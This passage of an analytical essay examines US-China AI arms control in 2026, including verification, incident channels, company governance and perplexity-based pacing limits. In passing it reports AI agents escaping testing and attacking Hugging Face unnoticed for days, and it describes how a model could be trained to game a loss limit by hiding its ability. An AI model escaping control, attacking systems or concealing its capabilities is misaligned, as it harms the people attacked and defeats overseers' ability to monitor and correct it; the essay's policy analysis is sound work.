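The nuclear record is more mixed than its best systems suggest. No state has built a nuclear weapon while it was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities under the original inspection rules, which concentrated on declared sites. After Iraq came close to a bomb, governments drew up stronger rules that let inspectors visit suspicious sites. Baker finds no known major failure under these rules, but also very few known attempts to cheat. In 2021 the IAEA was still looking into possible undeclared activity in 60 of the 132 states that had accepted them. A verification system for AI that began with declared data centres would probably repeat the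 early mistake, and governments might not have a chance to correct it.

Daley is more sceptical. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain size and let a joint body monitor it. This is less ambitious than a cap, since both would remain free to develop whatever they liked. They might both want it if they feared surprise more than they valued secrecy. But a country that expected a small lead to become permanent would not want to give its rival any warning.

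Daley mainly argues that the usual problems of verification make each other worse when the subject is AI. Suppose a company gives inspectors a detailed log of a data centre's electricity use. Inspectors can use the log to confirm that a training run stayed within its declared size, but a good analyst may also learn from it how often the run failed and perhaps something about the model's design. The company therefore asks to provide only daily averages. These leave room for doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand more access. Better AI tools help inspectors detect cheating, but they also extract more secrets from the same log.

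This is a gap in Baker's argument, because he considers secrecy, cost and politics one at a time. A measure that makes one of them manageable could make another unmanageable. The INF inspectors had less of this problem, since a missile's length reveals little about how to build one. However, Daley's argument applies most to raw data. If a chip could prove that a run was within the limit without revealing anything else, even a better analyst could extract nothing more. Cryptographers know how to do this for some calculations, but doing it efficiently across tens of thousands of chips that both governments trust is still a research problem.

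### Ferguson's case for détente

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) emphasises politics more than technology. He describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. He compares the present with the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the nuclear competition was similarly unrestrained, and calls for a rapid move to a new détente based on AI arms control. He expects détente to make American AI companies behave better too, because the superpower rivalry encourages them to act ruthlessly.

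The comparison is helpful in one respect, because American and Soviet leaders limited their weapons while they were still rivals. They went on competing in Africa, Asia and space while the limits were in force. Ferguson's argument therefore does not depend on the United States and China settling their dispute over Taiwan before they agree to limit AI.

But the history also suggests that détente will be slow. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a hotline and a partial test ban only after the Cuban missile crisis. SALT I came almost a decade later, and the Soviet Union spent much of that time catching up. If AI follows the same course, serious limits will come only after a frightening accident and after China has closed the gap in hardware. Ferguson sensibly wants leaders to act without waiting for a crisis, though Cold War leaders did not do so.

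The effect on companies is also doubtful. American developers compete mainly with one another, so Anthropic and OpenAI would still have reason to hurry even if China slowed down. An agreement would restrain them only if the American government turned it into domestic rules, and Ferguson himself stresses that the government has deliberately chosen not to regulate AI.

### American and Chinese diplomacy in 2026

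Writing in June, Ferguson saw little sign of an agreement on AI. Shortly before President Xi Jinping visited Washington for a three-day summit in September, American officials proposed to China's vice premier, He Lifeng, that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced a channel for such incidents, a dialogue on AI to be held in November, and a plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces, but no major breakthrough.

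On 10 November Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods would be more useful than discussing risks in general, because a good test for dangerous abilities works on any country's models. It would also be more sensitive, because a government that shows how it tests for hacking skills may reveal which weaknesses it worries about.

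Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), quotes Xi as calling for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not indicate whether the promised dialogue took place. Trump spoke in favour of cooperation on "super intelligence", but told other Asia-Pacific leaders the same day that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of it (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026).

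Bessent was more specific the next day, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese account mentions human control only in general terms, so it is unclear whether both sides think they made this promise. The promise Bessent described still goes further than the understanding Xi and President Joe Biden reached in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons.

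Competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government announced its latest limits on China's access to chips. Analysts interviewed in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect these limits to test a fragile détente. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

#### Confidence-building measures

Lonergan (2026) argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the September agreements are confidence-building measures, not arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that give rivals a clearer view of each other and reduce the risk of accidental war. The agreements do not slow AI development, alter the balance between the two countries or include any means of verification or enforcement.

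Her distinction prevents the agreements from being credited with limits they do not impose. Schelling and Halperin would have called them arms control, but they would have agreed that a hotline does not limit anyone's weapons. It is unclear whether such measures lead to limits. The 1963 hotline came before SALT I, which suggests that they can, but the fear of nuclear war could explain both.

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal limits on AI, because governments are still working out what they want from it and the technology could change during the negotiations. They recommend confidence-building measures in the meantime. Waiting has a drawback if progress is fast, because negotiations also take time. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate, and AI companies release several generations of models in that time.

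### What the two countries could agree on now

#### Incident notices

An agreement to notify each other when something has gone wrong would require the least of either government. A close precedent is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese bank, a prompt message could persuade Chinese officials that the attack was an accident and give them the information they needed to stop it.

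They might not believe the message, because a government that had attacked the bank deliberately would say the same thing. Technical details, such as a way to identify the agent and shut it down, would help. The American government would also have to know about the escape, and OpenAI's agents were reportedly loose for days in July before anyone noticed.

A crisis channel is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Soviet officials had come to see crisis communication as protecting both sides, while Chinese officials have often treated it as a favour to withhold when relations are bad. Using the new channel regularly for minor incidents would make it harder to ignore in a serious one.

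#### Limits on use

Both governments are willing to say that humans must control nuclear weapons and major military operations. The promise is believable for nuclear weapons because no leader wants to be overruled by a machine, so they give up little by keeping it. For the same reason, it is poor evidence that either government would accept a limit that required it to give up something it wanted.

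The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions or on any way to hold one another to account. With the help of AI, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in one day, or about one every 86 seconds. Many officers would have shared the work, and a human may have approved every strike. But a person who has a minute or two to check a computer's recommendation, and is inclined to trust it, has little control over the decision.

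It is nearly impossible to verify that a weapon needs human approval to fire. A drone that does looks exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can turn the first into the second overnight. The governments could still agree on what counts as a major military action and on how long a human must have to decide. They could also build automatic barriers into their own command systems to stop AI from taking steps that might lead to nuclear war. The Arms Control Association recommends that they discuss such barriers, and each government would benefit from its own even if the other cheated.

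#### Limits on development

A verified limit on training is not achievable for now. The American president opposes it, the two countries' computing capacities are very unequal, and nobody has built the chip-based checks that Baker considers essential. Daley's proposal to declare large training runs without limiting them would be easier to implement, but it needs most of the same equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on the threat of sabotage to enforce limits, but that threat would make states even less willing to reveal where their data centres are.

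The necessary research would cost little compared with what the two countries spend on AI. The organisation that runs the global network for detecting nuclear tests spent about $100 million on verification in 2020. Ferguson puts the budget of CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, at $10 million.

The two governments could start with a trial. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists set up instruments at each other's nuclear test sites and measured one explosion in each country, to find out whether their methods worked and what secrets the measurements revealed. Two years later, their governments ratified a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests, which they had held up partly because they disagreed about verification. A similar trial for AI could use one data centre in each country, with older chips training a model nobody considers secret. Inspectors would try to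 detect a training run that broke agreed rules, while the hosts would try to find out how much else the inspectors could learn.

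## Private companies as parties to a strategic competition

The two governments that agreed in 2026 to warn each other about AI incidents own few of the systems that might cause them. Cold War theory seldom dealt with this situation. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz explained much of what states do by the lack of any authority above them. Nobody will protect a state or enforce the promises others make to it, so it watches its rivals' weapons and arms itself. Private companies built American missiles and lobbied for more of them, but the government owned the finished weapons that presidents threatened to use or agreed by treaty to limit.

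An AI company in California has an authority above it, the American government, which can license, subsidise, stop or take over the company. Its main rivals are under the same government.

### Rivals under one government

Much of the race logic still applies to companies. The model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which competitors give up safety to come first, requires only a valuable prize and a close contest. A company should fear losing less than a country does, because its engineers can find other jobs and it does not risk invasion. In the model, that corresponds to lower enmity, which makes the race safer. But investors can abandon a company within a year or two of its falling behind, so its managers may not be able to wait as long as a government can.

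Deterrence hardly applies between companies. OpenAI can't threaten to sabotage Anthropic's data centres, because its executives would go to prison. The US government can deter both companies more easily than it could deter the Soviet Union, because it knows where they are and they cannot retaliate.

Fines and lawsuits cannot take more from a company than it has. Suppose a release would earn a company $15 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion. If the company is worth $1 trillion, it can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is $10 billion and it can still expect to profit from the release. Penalties can therefore discourage ordinary carelessness, but for the largest dangers the government has to step in beforehand.

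### Rivals under different governments

Anthropic and DeepSeek are subject to different governments, and no authority governs both, so competition between them recreates the problem Waltz described among states. An American rule binds Anthropic but not DeepSeek, which gives every American company an argument against strict rules. Each government also has to control its own companies before it can promise anything to the other.

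Threats against a government also depend on its power over private companies. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, China would warn the American government to halt a project. To comply, the president would need the legal power to halt it. Officials got Mythos taken offline in June, but stopping a company's research for a year would be much harder to defend in court. China's government can probably act faster. In November 2020 its regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin.

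An attack on a missile silo would plainly have been an attack on the state that owned it, but a data centre may belong to an American company, stand in a third country and serve hospitals in several others. A state that sabotaged one might expect a milder response because the data centre was private property, and it could easily misjudge that response.

Treaties can cover the activities of private companies. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires the state to authorise and supervise them. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also allows international inspections of private chemical plants. Both treaties work through governments, so the first step for AI would be domestic laws that give inspectors access to AI companies.

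### Who may release a model

An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. Gibbons compares this authority with the power of a frontier company's chief executive to release a model that could eventually harm millions of people. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first.

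Missiles kill within half an hour of launch, while a released model does its damage later, through the people who misuse it. Gibbons quotes two experts writing in *Foreign Affairs*, who object that nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog" to giving the public a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve. They are right, since no government ever sold warheads to the public. The objection is strongest for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. A company that keeps the weights can withdraw a model, as Anthropic did in June, but it cannot undo what users have already done with it.

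The case for requiring a second signature is stronger for AI releases than for nuclear launches. The usual defence of a president's sole authority to launch is that a leader under attack may have only minutes to decide. A company releasing a model doesn't face that deadline, so it has time to get someone else's approval.

A check on release would still miss some of the danger, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were in testing, and companies use unreleased models for their own research. The decision that matters may be whether to give a new model access to the company's own computers, and the chief executive might never hear about that decision.

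In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies now both measure risk and decide whether it is acceptable, and that they use talk of an arms race with China to justify looser limits than Cold War engineers accepted. They look back to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, but he thought that in a democracy experts should measure the risk and the public's representatives should decide whether to accept it.

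Their account of the Cold War is somewhat too favourable. Governments exposed people to fallout from nuclear tests without asking them, and the public had little say in how many warheads to build. But the standard they take from Starr is good, and neither a chief executive nor a secret review by an intelligence agency meets it.

### From contracts to nationalisation

In *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power*, Davutoğlu describes how the American government has so far drawn AI companies into national security without nationalising them, through defence contracts, testing, early access to models and export controls. Each step looks modest, but together they make a commercial model part of the state's capability. Davutoğlu worries that this will happen before civilian oversight has developed, with decisions made in classified settings where the public cannot contest them.

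Under a contract, the state gets what it buys, but the company can refuse anything else, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. One can see that refusal as a useful check on the military or as a private company overruling an elected government. Secret review of the kind the NSA reportedly carries out is quick and discreet, but companies cannot know in advance what it requires.

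Licensing would replace private requests with public rules that courts can interpret, and it would apply to newcomers as well as to companies with government connections. Nuclear reactor operators have worked under licences for decades. Critics of licensing expect it to be slow and to favour large companies that can afford the paperwork. Regulators also know much less about what makes an AI model safe than about reactors.

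A joint project would go further by giving the state a share in decisions. Comsat, the company Congress created in 1962 to run communications satellites, is a Cold War precedent. Telephone companies and private investors owned it, but the president appointed three of its 15 directors. A similar company for AI could combine private skill with public control, though three directors may have little influence over the other 12.

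Aschenbrenner recommends something close to nationalisation, partly to keep out spies. Nationalisation would also end the race between American companies and put a decisive technology in the hands of people whom voters can remove. But the president could not do it alone. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress.

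The greater objection to nationalisation is how much power it would concentrate. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say that commercial competition helps prevent this. The argument serves their company's interests, but it has some force. Nationalisation would transfer control of advanced AI from several chief executives to one president, who already commands the armed forces and can order a nuclear launch alone. Leaving control with the companies is also dangerous, since one of them might get so far ahead that neither its competitors nor the government could restrain it.

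Licensing divides power better than either extreme, because the company that builds a model, the agency that approves it and the court that hears an appeal are all separate. It would work only if the agency could keep up with AI development, and Congress has not yet created one.

### Limits agreed between companies

Several companies have asked for limits on themselves. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would first work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever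 others did.

The White House Accord followed later that month. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is voluntary and relies partly on oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

OpenAI made a more specific proposal in November. Altman and Brockman suggested limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which companies could pass only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped, and that this had hurt its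 competitive position. The proposal did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

#### Perplexity

It did suggest something to measure. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity.

A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. Averaging over a long text gives the model's loss, and

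perplexity = e^(average loss)

A loss of 1.0 gives a perplexity of 2.72, and a loss of 0.9 gives 2.46. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 2.46 means that the model's predictions are, on average, about as uncertain as a choice between two and a half equally likely options. Pachocki's measure applies to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards the model for completing tasks.

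In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects major new abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2. He wants developers to agree on a limit and stay behind it until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. This is pressing because loss has started to fall much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's published figures for 13 models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

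#### Checking the number

Loss has an advantage over most tests of ability because developers can measure it during training. They could stop training when loss reaches an agreed level, whereas a test of hacking skill may reveal the danger only after the model has been built.

The published figures are not comparable, however, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,170. If one company's software divides the passage into 1,300 tokens, its loss per token is 0.9. If the other's divides it into 1,560, its loss per token is 0.75, and it seems to be far ahead. Dividing by the number of characters instead would give both models the same figure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity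 as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared test text.

That body would need access to models the companies have not released. An American law could require this, which is a large advantage over an agreement between states, but commercial secrecy would still be an obstacle. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let the independent evaluator study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, which may satisfy a rival that trusts METR, but a Chinese official would probably want to see the evidence.

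#### Gaming the number

Companies usually want their models to do well on tests, but a limit based on test scores would give them a reason to score badly. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, even though it may be extremely capable.

Inspectors would notice that trick, but a milder one can still make a model look much weaker than it is. If a company trains a model with a loss of 0.70 to give one token in every hundred a probability of one in a million, each of those tokens has a loss of 13.8 and the average rises to 0.83. That difference equals about six years of progress at the pre-2026 rate. Inspectors could look for a few strangely high losses, or give the model a little extra training to recover the hidden ability. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors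 to catch the worst cases, but note that it may be unclear whether an unusual training method is cheating or research.

#### Moving the effort elsewhere

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit when used alone. The table uses figures from Kaplan's reply, as reported by the Chinese technology writer 极客慢生活 (2026) in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*. The scores come from Anthropic's internal index of general capability, and the perplexities are calculated from the losses.

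| OpenAI model | Loss | Perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | about 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | about 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | about 2.47 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different abilities, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic made the index and is not a neutral party, but OpenAI's own figures support the same conclusion. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. If companies had agreed in 2023 to go no lower than GPT-4's loss, they could have made nearly all the progress of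 those years without breaking the agreement.

SALT I had a similar gap, since it limited missile launchers but let both sides add warheads. Kaplan thinks the substitute could be more dangerous in this case. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the argument that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to make a model pursue aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

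A limit on training also lets unused knowledge build up, because researchers could keep inventing better methods while the limit held. A spy or a company that broke the agreement could then apply those methods all at once. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research into better pretraining methods as well as the training of new models.

Other measures have problems too. The computing power used in a single training run is easier to estimate from outside, but 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports an Anthropic co-founder's statement that most Claude models released this year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. Kaplan would track a finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities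 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, even an incomplete one, because it would slow progress somewhat and companies could add to it later. That seems reasonable if an outside body runs it and the companies treat it as a first step. It would do harm if governments mistook it for an effective restraint and stopped looking for a better one.

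#### Permission to agree

Two governments can agree to slow AI development, but no court will enforce their agreement. Courts could enforce an agreement between American companies, but competition law may forbid the companies to make one, because an agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly looks much like a cartel. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a lawsuit filed in September that accuses the four companies of having already made such an agreement, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers.

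AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt by the leaders to keep others out. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and argue that safety talks can go ahead without an exemption. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. The Soviet Union distrusted the Baruch Plan for much the same reason, because the United States proposed it while it alone had atomic weapons.

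Suspicion about the companies' motives is a good reason not to let them design a slowdown privately, though it does not show that a slowdown would be bad for the public. They can probably share safety tests under existing law. A cap on how capable their products may become is harder to justify, because the public cannot easily tell whether the companies adopted it for safety or for profit. Congress could avoid this problem by setting the cap itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, moved in this direction in November by proposing legislation with speed limits and compulsory testing.

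#### The missing Chinese companies

No Chinese company signed the White House Accord or took part in the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic. If Chinese models are eight months behind and American ones stop improving, Chinese developers would catch up in eight months at their current pace. They might take longer, because some of them learn from American models and would have nothing new to copy. Amodei wants to keep restricting chip exports while American companies slow down, to preserve the lead. The restrictions could make a pause safer for the United States, but they give China little reason to join one.

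Chinese companies would be easier to check in one respect, because they often publish their models' weights. When they publish the weights from before reinforcement learning, anyone with enough chips can measure the model's loss at that stage. This method does not work for models they have not released.
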